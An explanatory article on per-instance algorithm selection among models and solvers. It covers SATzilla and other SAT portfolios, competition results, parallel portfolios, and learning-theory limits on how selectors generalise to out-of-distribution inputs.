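# Per-instance algorithm selection among models as a hedge against out-of-distribution inputs

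## Choosing an algorithm for each input, and what unfamiliar inputs change

Per-instance algorithm selection is the task of choosing, separately for each input, which of several algorithms should handle it. The task arises when a kind of problem has several good methods and none is best on every input. The usual example is propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Some SAT solvers search a tree of partial assignments. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) explains that developers design these solvers for structured formulas of the kind industry produces. Local search solvers start from a complete assignment and repair it step by step, and they are designed for randomly generated formulas. Using a single solver for every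 formula means giving up one of these strengths. Algorithms that fail on different instances are called complementary. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) reports complementarity for practically every hard decision and optimisation problem that researchers have studied closely, and for machine learning too.

Complementarity may be useful for more than saving time. A model that performs well on the inputs its developers had will later receive other kinds of inputs, and a different model might do better on those. If a selection rule could send each unfamiliar input to the model that handles it best, keeping several models would hedge against having chosen the wrong one. But the selection rule is also trained, usually on the same familiar inputs, so it may fail on the same inputs as the models.

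### Rice's formulation

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave the task the form that researchers still use; the Purdue University report appeared in print the following year. The model has these parts:

- The problem space contains every instance *x* that might turn up. An instance is the single thing a choice concerns: a formula, an objective function, an image, a dataset or a prompt, depending on the field.
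- The feature space contains the measurements *f(x)* that one can take of an instance before choosing.
- The algorithm space contains the candidates. In practice this is a fixed, finite set, the pool or portfolio.
- The performance measure *m(a, x)* gives the result of running algorithm *a* on instance *x*, as a runtime, an error or a score.
- The selection mapping *S* takes the features and returns a member of the pool, *S(f(x))*. Most people now call it a selector, or a router when the pool consists of language models.

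Rice's simplest version mapped instances directly to algorithms, without using features. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, regards adding features as the step that often makes the approach feasible, because a rule based on features can apply to an instance that nobody has run before.

Suppose a formula has 10,000 variables and 42,000 clauses (a clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold). The selector uses only *f(x)*, which in this case might be the two counts and their ratio, 4.2. It has learned to estimate each solver's runtime from these three numbers, using results from running every solver on every training formula. Here it estimates 3,000 seconds for tree search and 40 seconds for local search, so *S(f(x))* is the local search solver. Local search finishes after 55 seconds, which is the value of *m*. The runtime of tree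 search on this formula remains unknown because only the selected solver is run.

A selector can learn the mapping in several ways. The example used regression, estimating each algorithm's performance and choosing the algorithm with the best estimate, as the early SAT selector SATzilla did. Lindauer and colleagues describe other methods, such as clustering the training instances and assigning an algorithm to each cluster, predicting the winner for each pair of algorithms and counting votes, or stacking several such predictors. When the pool consists of models that answer correctly or incorrectly, the selector can replace runtime estimates with those of a correctness predictor, a classifier that estimates whether a given model will answer a given input correctly. Comparing these estimates across models makes sense only if they are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence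 matches the actual frequency of correct answers.

All these rules return a member of the pool no matter what features an input has. A clustering selector, for example, assigns an instance to the nearest cluster even when the instance is far from all of them. Unless the designer adds a test for distance or uncertainty and a default model for inputs that fail it, the choice for an unfamiliar input looks as well founded as any other.

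Rice, as quoted by Kotthoff, considered the choice of features among the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem. Features can also take a long time to compute. For industrial SAT formulas, according to Lindauer and colleagues, computing some of them can use more than half of the total time budget.

### Best single model, oracle and gap closed

A selector has to beat the best single model: the pool member with the best average on the training data, used for everything. The upper bound is the oracle, an imaginary selector that picks the best member for each instance. (Papers on solvers call these the single best solver and the virtual best solver.)

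Take a pool of two. Model A is right on 80% of inputs and model B on 70%, and on 60% of inputs both are right. Then only A is right on 20%, only B on 10%, and neither on the last 10%. The best single model is A, at 80%. The oracle reaches 60 + 20 + 10 = 90%. A selector that scores 85% has covered half the distance:

gap closed = (selector − best single model) / (oracle − best single model) = (85 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.5

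The selector's choice matters only on the 30% of inputs where exactly one model is right. Always choosing A gets two thirds of these right, so a selector must choose correctly on more than two thirds of them to gain anything. The selector with 85% overall accuracy does so on five in six. Tossing a coin for each input would give 75% overall accuracy and a gap closed of −0.5. A selector can be much better than chance and still do worse than always choosing A.

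Lindauer and colleagues ran two open competitions for selectors and scored them by how much of the gap between the best single algorithm and the oracle remained. A score of 0 matches the oracle, 1 matches the best single algorithm, and anything above 1 is worse than not using selection. In 2017 the winner averaged 0.38 across eleven collections of problems, while two of the eight entries scored 2.10 and 2.51. The organisers had not deliberately made the test instances differ from the training instances, so selectors can fall well below the baseline even on ordinary held-out data. Leading selectors do much better, closing between 25% and 96% of the gap on combinatorial problems, according to Kerschke and colleagues.

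Part of that spread comes from the pools of algorithms. In the 2017 competition, the oracle beat the best single solver by a factor of 265 on one set of quantified Boolean formulas, but by a factor of only 1.02 on a task of choosing among 30 machine-learning algorithms for 105 datasets. The organisers tried a simple selector on 100 random splits of the machine-learning data. In half of the splits it closed no more than a tenth of the gap between the best single algorithm and the oracle, and in 18% it did worse than the best single algorithm. When the possible gain is this small, small selection errors can cancel it. Luck also plays a part. The organisers reran the winning system on one task with 1,500 random seeds and found that its competition score had been very lucky. With its median score, it would have come third overall.

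Chance can also inflate the oracle's score. If two copies of the same model are each right 70% of the time, with independent random errors, the oracle scores 91% because it picks a correct copy after the fact whenever there is one, but no real selector could exceed 70%. Lindauer and colleagues describe this problem in a collection of random SAT formulas, where the data included only one run of each highly randomised solver. Most selectors in 2015 achieved nothing on it, and the organisers concluded that the collection was unsuitable for studying selection. A large gap between the best single model and the oracle is therefore weaker evidence of complementarity when the models' outputs vary from run to run.

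### Other ways to use several models

Selection chooses one model before running any of them, so it takes little computation: only computing the features and running the chosen model. It is less clear whether selection is a hedge. If the selector chooses poorly on unfamiliar inputs, the user has only shifted the risk from the model to the selector.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, with equal, fixed or per-input weights. Every member runs on every input, so five models take five times as much compute as one. With equal or fixed weights, an ensemble is a real hedge because it doesn't depend on judging which member suits the input, and it helps whenever the members' errors do not coincide. But if one robust model is right about an unusual input and four others share a mistake, the average will usually be wrong, whereas a good selector would have chosen the robust model. Weights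 that vary with the input can fix this, but the rule that sets them must then be able to identify which models suit the input, just as a selector must.

With solvers, a better option than averaging is to run them all in parallel and stop as soon as one solves the instance. This is called a parallel portfolio. Kerschke and colleagues note that it comes very close to the oracle's time with one processor per algorithm. On a single processor, that time is multiplied by roughly the number of algorithms. The approach works because a solver that has finished has solved the instance. This isn't true of classifiers, which always produce a label, right or wrong, and how fast they produce it doesn't indicate whether it is right.

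Trying models in turn lies between these. Solver researchers call this a schedule, in which each algorithm gets a limited time before the next one starts. For predictive models the usual name is a cascade, in which one model answers and the input goes to another model if the answer fails a check. The extra computation goes to failed attempts and the check. Failed attempts can waste a lot of a schedule's time, and Lindauer and colleagues found schedules a poor choice on one set of industrial formulas so hard that even the best single solver often needed all the time available. How well a cascade hedges against unfamiliar inputs depends on its check. Running a program against tests is a check that does not depend on how familiar the task is. A model's own confidence is much less reliable, since a model can be confidently wrong on exactly the inputs that are unlike its training data.

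Abstaining means giving no answer or handing the input to a person. It prevents some wrong answers but produces no right ones, and it leaves inputs unanswered or takes up a person's time. Limiting the damage in this way is enough where an error is much worse than a delay. Abstaining also requires less of the system than selection does, because the system has to detect that an answer is unreliable but doesn't have to identify a model that would be reliable. Reverting to a default model is a milder response, since every input still gets an answer, and on those inputs the result is exactly what the default model would have given.

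Practical systems mix these. On problems where runtime was the measure, most entries in the 2017 competition began with a short schedule to solve easy instances before computing any features. Kerschke and colleagues also discuss selectors that pick several algorithms for an instance and run them in parallel. This limits the effect of bad choices, though it would be pointless if the selector were perfect.

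### When the link from features to best model holds

The research network COSEAL, which works on the selection and configuration of algorithms, states the task with a detail that matters here. In COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* the goal is a mapping *s* that optimises the expected performance

E<sub>x∼D</sub> [ *m(x, s(x))* ]

where *D* is a given distribution over instances. An instance is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the selector's training instances, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A selector that is excellent under *D* has, by this definition, promised nothing about a different distribution. To find out, experimenters commonly remove a held-out family (a whole benchmark, domain or task) from training and use it only for testing, which is harsher than setting aside a random tenth of the same data.

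For any given feature values, some pool member does best on average on instances with those values. A shift can leave this link between features and best solver unchanged and alter only how often each set of feature values occurs. Suppose that nine in ten training formulas were random and one in ten was industrial, and that the proportions later reverse. A selector that had learned the right solver for each type still chooses correctly, while the single solver that was best on the old mixture does less well. Selection therefore gains more over that solver after the shift than before, which makes this the favourable case for the hedge. However, if the new feature values were rare or absent in training, the selector's estimate of the link there is little more than a guess, even if the true link is stable.

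A shift can also break the link between features and running time. Suppose another formula arrives with 10,000 variables and 42,000 clauses, this time from the verification of a computer chip. Its features are the same as before, so the selector again estimates 40 seconds for local search. But on this formula local search runs until the time limit, while tree search would have finished in a minute. More training data from the old source would not help. Better features might, because measuring the formula's structure would distinguish the chip formula from the random one, and some training formulas might share that structure. Whether a shift breaks the link therefore depends partly on what the selector measures.

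In a survey of the field, Kotthoff sees little hope of a good mapping if the training sample is unrepresentative or the features fail to separate the classes of problem. Kerschke and colleagues, in another survey, consider it natural that a selector generalises only to instances similar enough to those in the benchmark used to build it. They suggest widening the benchmark by generating artificial instances that are very easy for one solver and very hard for another, and they discuss selectors that keep learning in use. Both approaches are sensible, but they work by making unfamiliar inputs familiar, and the second also requires someone to check how well each choice turned out.

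A broader objection to algorithm selection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which state that, averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm performs the same. Kotthoff points out that the theorems would also cover selectors, so gains on some problems would come with losses on others. Kerschke and colleagues reply, in effect, that for search problems the result strictly applies only if completely arbitrary problems are allowed, and that the problems people want to solve have compact descriptions and aren't arbitrary. That seems right, and it answers the claim that selection is futile, but it doesn't show that a selector will work on any particular new source. To succeed there, a selector has to rely on something the new instances share with the old ones.

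Three conditions have to hold together for selection to help out of distribution:

- The pool is still complementary on the inputs that now arrive. If the shift makes every model fail on the same instances, even the oracle gains nothing.
- The features reveal which model is better on those inputs.
- The link that the selector learned in training carries over to them.

The last two conditions are distinct, because the features may contain everything needed to choose well on unfamiliar inputs while the rule learned on familiar inputs uses them wrongly. An experimenter can tell which condition failed by training a second selector, with the same features, on some of the new inputs. If it succeeds where the original failed, the features were adequate and the original rule was at fault. The experimenter can test complementarity with the oracle's score on the new inputs, subject to the caution about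 chance. Learning theory can turn versions of these conditions into formal guarantees, but someone still has to check whether the inputs meet the conditions.

### What an imperfect selector costs

Selection can reduce overall accuracy even when another model is clearly better on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one input in ten is unfamiliar, and a standard model is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while a robust model is right on 80% and 70%. The selector in the last row sends 30% of the unfamiliar inputs to the robust model, but also mistakenly sends it 10% of the familiar ones.

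| Rule | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the standard model | 90% | 50% | 86.0% |
| Always the robust model | 80% | 70% | 79.0% |
| Perfect sorting by familiarity | 90% | 70% | 88.0% |
| Imperfect selector | 89% | 56% | 85.7% |

The selector diverts 30% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, and overall accuracy is 0.3 points lower than with no selection. Familiar inputs are nine times as common, so false alarms outnumber correct diversions three to one. Diverting an unfamiliar input raises expected accuracy on it by 20 points, while diverting a familiar one lowers it by 10. To break even with false alarms at 10%, the selector would have to catch 45% of unfamiliar inputs, or 4.5 times the false-alarm rate.

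This arithmetic assumes that each model's accuracy within a group does not depend on the routing, so the familiar inputs sent to the robust model are no harder or easier, for either model, than those that stay with the standard model. Real selectors may well violate this. If the standard model would have got most of the diverted familiar inputs wrong, the true result is better than 85.7% and could even exceed the 88.0% of perfect sorting. If the standard model would mostly get them right and the robust model would not, the result is worse. The 88.0% is the lowest score an oracle could have here, since an oracle also chooses the better model for each input within a group.

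Whether the selector is worth using also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. With the same two diversion rates, its overall accuracy exceeds the standard model's once more than one input in seven is unfamiliar. Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, but someone who wants a hedge may care more about errors on unfamiliar inputs. The selector raises accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from 50% to 56% and lowers it by one point on familiar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, the selector is better than the standard model for anyone who considers an error on an unfamiliar input more than one and a half times as bad as an error on a familiar one. Once it is about six times as bad, using the robust model for every input is better than either.

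## SAT solver portfolios and the solver competitions

Engineers translate scheduling, planning and hardware verification tasks into SAT formulas, and developers enter their solvers in regular competitions to see which solves the most. The results show that the solvers complement one another strongly. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) reports figures for one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, which used 300 formulas from applications. The best of the 35 solvers solved 77% of them, while an oracle choosing the best solver for each formula would have solved 92%. The difference is about 45 formulas that the best solver failed to solve but at least one other solver could.

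### How SATzilla chooses a solver

SATzilla, built at the University of British Columbia, was the first selector to win SAT competitions regularly. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011; first published in a journal in 2008) describe the version that competed in 2007. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, in three categories: random, handmade and industrial. They ran seven solvers on each formula for up to 1,200 seconds and dropped those that none could solve. From these results they built a separate version for each category and one for all three together.

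Given a new formula, SATzilla takes these steps:

1. It runs one or two presolvers, which are solvers that get a few seconds each on every formula. If one of them succeeds, SATzilla stops.
2. It computes the formula's features, within a time limit.
3. If the feature computation fails or runs out of time, it hands the formula to a fixed backup solver.
4. Otherwise it predicts every solver's runtime from the features.
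5. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

The presolvers solved about 63% of the random formulas before they reached the selector. A tree-search solver solved 47.8% within five seconds, and a local search solver then solved 28.8% of the rest within two. Presolvers do not use features, so unfamiliar features cannot affect them, but they help only with formulas that one of them can solve quickly.

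The 2007 version used 48 features. Some are simple counts and ratios, and others describe the graph that links variables to the clauses they occur in. The rest come from probing, which means running a solver for about a second and recording how far it gets. Probing should help more than counting with unfamiliar formulas, because it measures how a solver behaves on the formula itself. Xu and colleagues allowed 60 seconds to compute all the features. This was not enough for 19% of the industrial formulas, so the backup solver ran on those. They had chosen it for its record on formulas that presolving had not solved and whose features took too long to compute.

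SATzilla's closest thing to a fallback is its backup solver, which runs when a formula's features take too long to compute. If an unfamiliar formula's features are quick to compute, SATzilla relies on its predictions as much as it would for any other formula.

The predictions come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. For each solver, let *y* be the logarithms of its runtimes on the training formulas, and let Φ be a table with one row per formula, holding selected features and products of pairs of features. The regression weights are

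*w* = (δ*I* + Φ<sup>T</sup>Φ)<sup>−1</sup> Φ<sup>T</sup>*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and δ = 0.001 sets the penalty. The predicted log runtime on a new formula is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. The logarithm matters because the same solver may need milliseconds for one formula and weeks for another of the same size. The products let the model fit curved relationships, but they make extrapolation risky. If two features are each ten times larger than anything in training, their product is a hundred times larger, and the prediction can be absurd.

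Runs that hit the time limit give only a lower bound on the true runtime. The procedure first fits the model as though these runs had finished at the limit. It then replaces each of their runtimes with the model's expected runtime for a run known to exceed the limit, refits the model, and repeats until the values converge.

Xu and colleagues also found runtimes easier to predict when they trained separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A new formula's status is unknown, so SATzilla estimates it with a classifier. It then combines the two models' predictions, using weights that depend on the formula's features and the classifier's output. The classifier was right on 94% of random formulas but only 70% of handmade ones.

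The last step in building the portfolio is choosing which solvers to keep. For the random category, SATzilla kept three of the seven. Dropping a solver can help a real selector, which might otherwise choose that solver on the wrong formulas, though it can never help an oracle.

### From runtime prediction to voting

A selector only needs to choose the right solver, so it doesn't need accurate runtime predictions. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of SATzilla that compares solvers in pairs. For each pair, a decision forest (99 decision trees that vote) predicts which solver will do better on the formula. Each forest's prediction counts as one vote, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes. The 31 solvers available in 2012 form 465 pairs.

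The forests are cost-sensitive, which Xu, Hutter and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* as weighting each training formula by the difference between the two solvers' performance on it. If one solver takes 10 seconds and the other 12, the formula has weight 2. If the second solver instead runs until a limit of 5,000 seconds, the weight is 4,990. The forest therefore learns mostly from formulas where choosing the wrong solver would waste a lot of time.

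Before computing the full set of features, the 2012 version also uses just the numbers of variables and clauses to predict whether the computation would take more than 90 seconds. If the prediction is over 90 seconds, it runs the backup solver immediately.

Xu and colleagues trained the voting method and the older regression method on the same data and compared them on the 2011 competition's formulas. The table gives the percentage of formulas solved within 5,000 seconds. The last column gives the gap closed by the voting method, computed from these percentages.

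| Category | Best single solver | SATzilla, regression | SATzilla, voting | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| Crafted | 49.7% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 0.68 |
| Random | 60.3% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 0.94 |

The regression version of SATzilla did worse than the best single solver on application formulas, although it had trained on formulas from the same competition. Selection is harder on these formulas partly because the solvers are similar. Most follow the design of the influential solver MiniSAT, and Xu and colleagues found that their runtimes on application formulas are tightly correlated. The solvers that contributed most to SATzilla often used unusual strategies to solve formulas the others could not, even though they were not the strongest overall.

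### Medals, and a ban

Versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in 2007, in categories with more than 30 competitors. In 2009 they again won three golds and two other medals. SATzilla's developers kept it out of the main competition in 2011 to avoid discouraging work on new solvers, but other portfolios entered. Two of them, 3S and ppfolio, together won seven golds and 16 other medals. SATzilla returned in 2012 and won the industrial and crafted categories, according to *Algorithm Portfolios Based on Cost-Sensitive Hierarchical Clustering* (Malitsky, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2013).

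From 2013 the SAT competitions excluded solvers that explicitly combine more than two others. Bischl and colleagues explain that the portfolios' victories drew attention away from new solver designs and caused resentment among their authors. The competitions later readmitted portfolios in a special track. The ban was understandable, but the main competition had also regularly tested selectors on formulas that other people chose after the selectors had been trained.

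### What ASlib and its challenges measure

ASlib, a public library of selection problems, gave researchers another way to compare selectors. Each problem, called a scenario, records the features of every instance and the performance of every algorithm on it. A researcher can therefore test a selector by looking up how the algorithms it chose performed, without running a solver. Each scenario also includes a file that fixes how to divide the instances into training and test sets.

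The two open challenges held by Lindauer and colleagues used these scenarios. In 2015 the organisers trained each submitted system, with up to 12 hours of computation per scenario, and tested it on ten splits. In 2017 participants trained their own systems. They received full results for the training instances but only features for the test instances, and submitted their choices for a single split.

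The main measure was penalised average runtime, PAR10, which counts an unsolved instance as ten times the time limit. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, one failure adds as much to the total as 500 instances that take 100 seconds each, so a selector's score depends mostly on how many instances it fails to solve. The organisers then converted this average into the share of the gap that the selector left open. The 2015 score averaged PAR10 with the number of instances solved and the extra time compared with the best solver for each instance.

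The 2015 winner, a version of SATzilla, left 0.37 of the gap open on average. Industrial SAT formulas were much harder for all the entrants. On the three industrial scenarios of the two challenges, the best entry left 0.87, 0.59 and 0.65 of the gap open. On one of them, the median entry did no better than the best single solver.

All these scores come from random splits, which test a selector only on instances like those it trained on. The similarity is especially close in SAT benchmarks because formulas come in families. In the 2007 competition, a family typically contained 5 to 40 similar formulas. If an experimenter randomly divides the formulas into ten parts and trains on nine, the chance that a test formula from a family of five has no relative in the training set is about one in ten thousand. For larger families the chance is practically zero. The selector can therefore do well by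 recognising the family and choosing the solver that suited it in training, without learning anything that applies to new families.

When the entrants did badly on one 2017 scenario, Lindauer and colleagues checked that its test set was similar enough to its training set. This is the right check for a fair contest between selectors, but it rules out the out-of-distribution inputs for which a hedge would matter.

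### Later competitions and unseen families

Some competition results test selectors on formulas later than those they were trained on. The SATzilla that won five medals in 2007 was trained only on formulas from 2002 to 2006, and its pool consisted of older solvers, but it beat newer solvers on formulas that the organisers had chosen independently. Its medals in the random category were for sets that included unsatisfiable formulas. Local search solvers took all three medals for satisfiable random formulas. The 2007 SATzilla used local search only for two seconds of presolving, and a good selection rule could not have made up for the lack of local search solvers in its pool.

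Xu and colleagues also simulated the 2007 industrial category with a version of SATzilla trained only on earlier data. It solved 87% of the formulas, compared with 82% for the best of that year's medallists. It ranked behind two of the medallists under the competition's scoring rule, which also rewarded speed and solving formulas that few others solved. The medallists were not in SATzilla's pool, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result is due to selection.

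A second experiment, on handmade formulas, did include the best single solver from the pool. That solver solved 72.4% of the formulas, while SATzilla, trained on older data, solved 80.4%. But across all categories, only 261 of the 1,704 test formulas (15%) came from 2007, so the older formulas could account for SATzilla's whole lead.

The 2011 competition offers a cleaner comparison. The portfolio 3S runs a fixed schedule of solvers for the first tenth of the time limit. It then finds the training formulas with the most similar features and gives the remaining time to the solver that did best on them. Its developers had trained it on data from before the competition. Xu and colleagues report that it solved 54.3% of the crafted formulas and 68.0% of the random ones, compared with 49.7% and 60.3% for the best single solver in each category. These baselines are strict because nobody could have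 known in advance which solvers would do best on the 2011 formulas. Part of the gain may come from the fixed schedule, though, which doesn't depend on the individual formula. A single solver, Glucose 2, won the gold medal in the application category.

Testing on formulas from a later year involves only a mild shift. Competitions reuse some formulas, and Xu and colleagues kept the repeats in their data. New formulas may also belong to old families, and the organisers keep the same broad categories. The results therefore support selection under gradual change, at least for crafted and random formulas. None of these experiments tested the harder case in which a whole family is missing from training.

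Malitsky and colleagues compared 3S, SATzilla's 2012 method and their own clustering method on identical random splits of SAT formulas. SATzilla solved 89.5% of the crafted formulas and 3S solved 81.8%, although 3S had won that category of the competition a year earlier. The nearest-neighbour rule in 3S gives every feature the same importance, so uninformative features can make the wrong training formulas look similar. The decision trees in the other two methods can ignore such features. This weakness in 3S would presumably be worse on a new family, where no training formula is similar, but random splits do not test this.

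*DaSAThco* (2025) deals with unseen families more directly. It uses a large language model to write sets of search heuristics for different types of formula, then trains a selector to match new formulas to these sets. It reports robust generalisation outside the training domains. A hedge requires such generalisation, but better heuristics could produce it without good selection. Comparing the selector with the best single set of heuristics from the same pool, on the same new formulas, would show how much selection contributes.

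*GraphBench* (2025), a collection of tests for machine learning on graphs, could support such an experiment. It provides measured runtimes for pools of complementary solvers chosen from the 2023 and 2024 SAT Competitions, and its formulas include a distinct family that encodes attacks on cryptographic hash functions. An experimenter could leave this family out of training and test whether the selector still beats the best single solver on it. The results might understate the benefit of selection, because the benchmark excludes generator settings that produced no formula that Kissat, the 2024 winner, could solve in 1 to 5,000 seconds. This removes any settings where Kissat fails and another solver succeeds, which are where selection would gain most.

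*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests the pool of solvers instead of the selector. It runs solvers that each specialise in one family on up to 100 formulas from each of the other families. Most of these specialists first check quickly whether they can handle the formula, and answer "unknown" if they can't. The study counts a specialist as not attempting a family if it gives this answer within a second on every formula sampled.

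This suggests choosing a solver differently, by running each specialist's quick test on the formula in turn and skipping the specialists whose tests reject it. If each of 30 tests finishes within a second, the whole round takes at most half a minute. An unfamiliar formula can still pass the test of a specialist that cannot solve it, and the study separately marks the families that a specialist attempted without a single verified solution. Such a mistake wastes only time, provided the system limits how long each specialist may run.

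### Sharing time among solvers

The most reliable hedge for SAT is the parallel portfolio, which needs no selector. If three solvers share one processor equally and one of them could solve the formula alone in 100 seconds, that solver will have had its 100 seconds after 300 seconds have passed. For *n* solvers with individual runtimes *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>, the time needed is at most

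*n* × min(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>)

apart from small losses for switching between them. This bound holds for every formula, familiar or not, because nothing in the method has been learned from data. A selector has no such bound. If it chooses a solver that never finishes, the user gets nothing, even when another solver would have needed one second.

On a single processor, the portfolio ppfolio starts three solvers and lets the operating system divide the time about equally among them. This simple program won 16 medals in the 2011 SAT competition, which suggests that much of a portfolio's benefit comes from having different solvers, even without a way to choose between them.

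Dividing the time limit equally among solvers can leave hard formulas unsolved. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, each of three solvers gets about 1,667 seconds. If only one of them can solve a formula, and needs 2,000 seconds to do so, the portfolio fails on a formula that this solver would have solved alone. Larger pools make this worse because each solver gets less time, about 161 seconds with 31 solvers.

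Selection can also be combined with time sharing. If the selector's choice gets half of the processor and the other two solvers get a quarter each, a good choice that needs 100 seconds finishes after 200, instead of the 300 it would take with equal shares. If the choice was bad and one of the other solvers needs 100 seconds, the answer arrives after 400. The selector speeds up familiar formulas, and its mistakes on unfamiliar ones at worst multiply the oracle's time by four. SATzilla does something similar on a small scale by reserving a few seconds for presolvers, which the selector does not choose. *Parallel SAT Solver Selection and Scheduling*, by Malitsky, Sabharwal and colleagues, extends a sequential portfolio to run its chosen solvers side by side on several processors.

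A solver portfolio depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. A solver that declares a formula satisfiable also gives an assignment, and a short program can check that the assignment satisfies every clause. This takes a fraction of a second, even for a formula with 42,000 clauses. If the assignment is wrong, the program rejects it and the other solvers keep running. The check uses only the definition of the problem, so it works equally well on families of formulas that nobody has seen before.

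An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to verify, because there is no assignment to test. The user must either trust the solver or have it write a proof for a separate program to check, and such proofs can be very long. Still, a correctly written solver gives this answer only after ruling out every assignment, so an unfamiliar formula slows the solver down without making its answer wrong.

A satisfying assignment can be checked against its formula, but an image classifier's label, such as "dog", or a language model's answer usually can't be checked this way. When a check does exist, as when a language model is asked for a proof that a proof checker can verify, a system can try several models and keep the first answer that passes. For most questions, someone still has to judge which model to trust on that input.

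## What learning theory can and cannot guarantee for a selector

A selector's training results are good evidence of how well it will choose on new inputs from the same source as its training data, and learning theory gives the amount of data it needs in that case. For inputs unlike any in training, a short proof shows that those results guarantee nothing about the selector's choices without a further assumption.

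### Guarantees on the training distribution

*A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats choosing an algorithm as a statistical learning problem. The learner receives a sample of instances from an unknown distribution *D*, along with every algorithm's cost on each instance. It succeeds in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if, with high probability, it picks an algorithm whose expected cost is close to the lowest available.

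For a finite pool, picking the model with the best sample average is enough. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. For ten models with scores between 0 and 1, it implies that about 7,500 instances are enough to put all ten averages within 0.02 of their expected values with 95% probability. A thousand models would need only about 13,200 instances.

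This covers the choice of a best single model. A selector chooses separately for each instance, so it has many more ways to fit accidents of the training data. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, gave the first guarantees for learning a pool and a selector together. Their pools consist of different settings of one algorithm's parameter, and they assume that performance on any instance is a step function of that parameter with at most *t* steps. They bound the generalisation error, which is the difference between a selector's average performance in training and its expected performance on *D*. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

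*H* × √((*d* + *κ* log *t*) / *N*)

where *H* is the range of the performance scale, *κ* the size of the pool and *N* the number of training instances. Quadrupling the training data halves the bound.

The remaining quantity, *d*, is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible a type of selector is. It is the size of the largest set of instances that can each be given two candidate pool members so that, for every way of picking one candidate per instance, some selector of that type makes exactly those picks. For a selector that predicts each member's performance with a linear formula, *d* is on the order of the number of features times the size of the pool, which is one weight per feature and member. With 48 features, that makes 336 weights for seven solvers and 1,488 for 31.

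A large pool can cause overfitting even if the selector is as simple as possible. Balcan and colleagues prove this with an example in which every selector sorts instances into the same *κ* groups, so *d* is zero and there is no sorting rule to learn. Training still has to choose a parameter setting for each group. If each group contains only one training instance, these *κ* choices can fit the results on those instances even when the results are due to chance. This overfitting comes from using the training data to choose the pool. A fixed pool of existing models avoids it, but *d* usually still grows with the size of the pool.

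Balcan and colleagues also ran an experiment with CPLEX, a commercial solver for integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers). They varied one parameter of its search and built pools of up to 20 settings, adding at each step the setting that helped most. The selector used 140 features to predict the size of the search tree each setting would produce. With 200,000 training instances, performance on new instances was still improving at ten settings, although the gap to training performance kept widening. With far fewer training instances, performance on new instances got worse once the pool grew beyond a certain size. The 2017 competition task with 30 machine-learning algorithms and only 105 datasets, on which a simple selector often gained almost nothing, looks like another case of too many options for the amount of training data.

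All these guarantees assume that future instances come from *D*, the source of the training instances. Even then, they apply only to average performance. A selector that scores two points below the oracle on average could choose the wrong model for every input in a group that makes up 2% of *D*.

The average loss still limits the loss after a shift that changes only how common each instance is. If no instance becomes more than *c* times as common, the selector's average loss relative to the oracle grows at most *c*-fold. In the earlier example, industrial formulas went from one in ten to nine in ten, so *c* is 9 and a two-point loss could become 18 points. If the shift introduces instances that the training source never produces, no finite *c* exists and the bound does not apply.

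### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the pool contains models A and B, and call an input unfamiliar if the training source never produces it. Consider two worlds that are identical on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, only A is right in world 1 and only B is right in world 2. Because the worlds differ only on inputs that the training source never produces, they generate the same training data with the same probabilities.

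Any selector, however it was trained, sends a random unfamiliar input to A with some probability *q*. Its choice depends only on its training data and the input, which are the same in both worlds, so *q* is the same too. Its expected accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is therefore *q* in world 1 and 1 − *q* in world 2. These add up to 1, so the smaller is at most one half. A coin toss gives one half in both worlds, so no selector has a better worst case. With *k* models, and *k* worlds in which a different model is the only one right, the worst-case accuracy is at most 1/*k*.

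More training data, better features and more computation do not affect the argument, because none of them makes the two worlds look different to the selector. Unlabelled examples of the new inputs don't help either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a version of the argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, for classifiers that learn from labelled data from an old source and unlabelled data from a new one. They constructed two labellings that agree on every input from the old source and disagree on every input from the new one. Whatever the classifier predicts, its error rates on the new source under the two labellings add up to 1.

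The construction assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in both sources. The old source produces only the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, and the new source only the even-numbered ones. Because no input occurs in both sources, the old data cannot rule out either of the two labellings. Covariate shift alone is therefore not enough for a guarantee.

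The two-worlds argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorems but requires only that two particular worlds be plausible, so it still holds if real problems are not arbitrary. The chip-verification formula that had the same features as a random formula shows how easily such a pair of worlds arises, at least for a selector that sees only those features.

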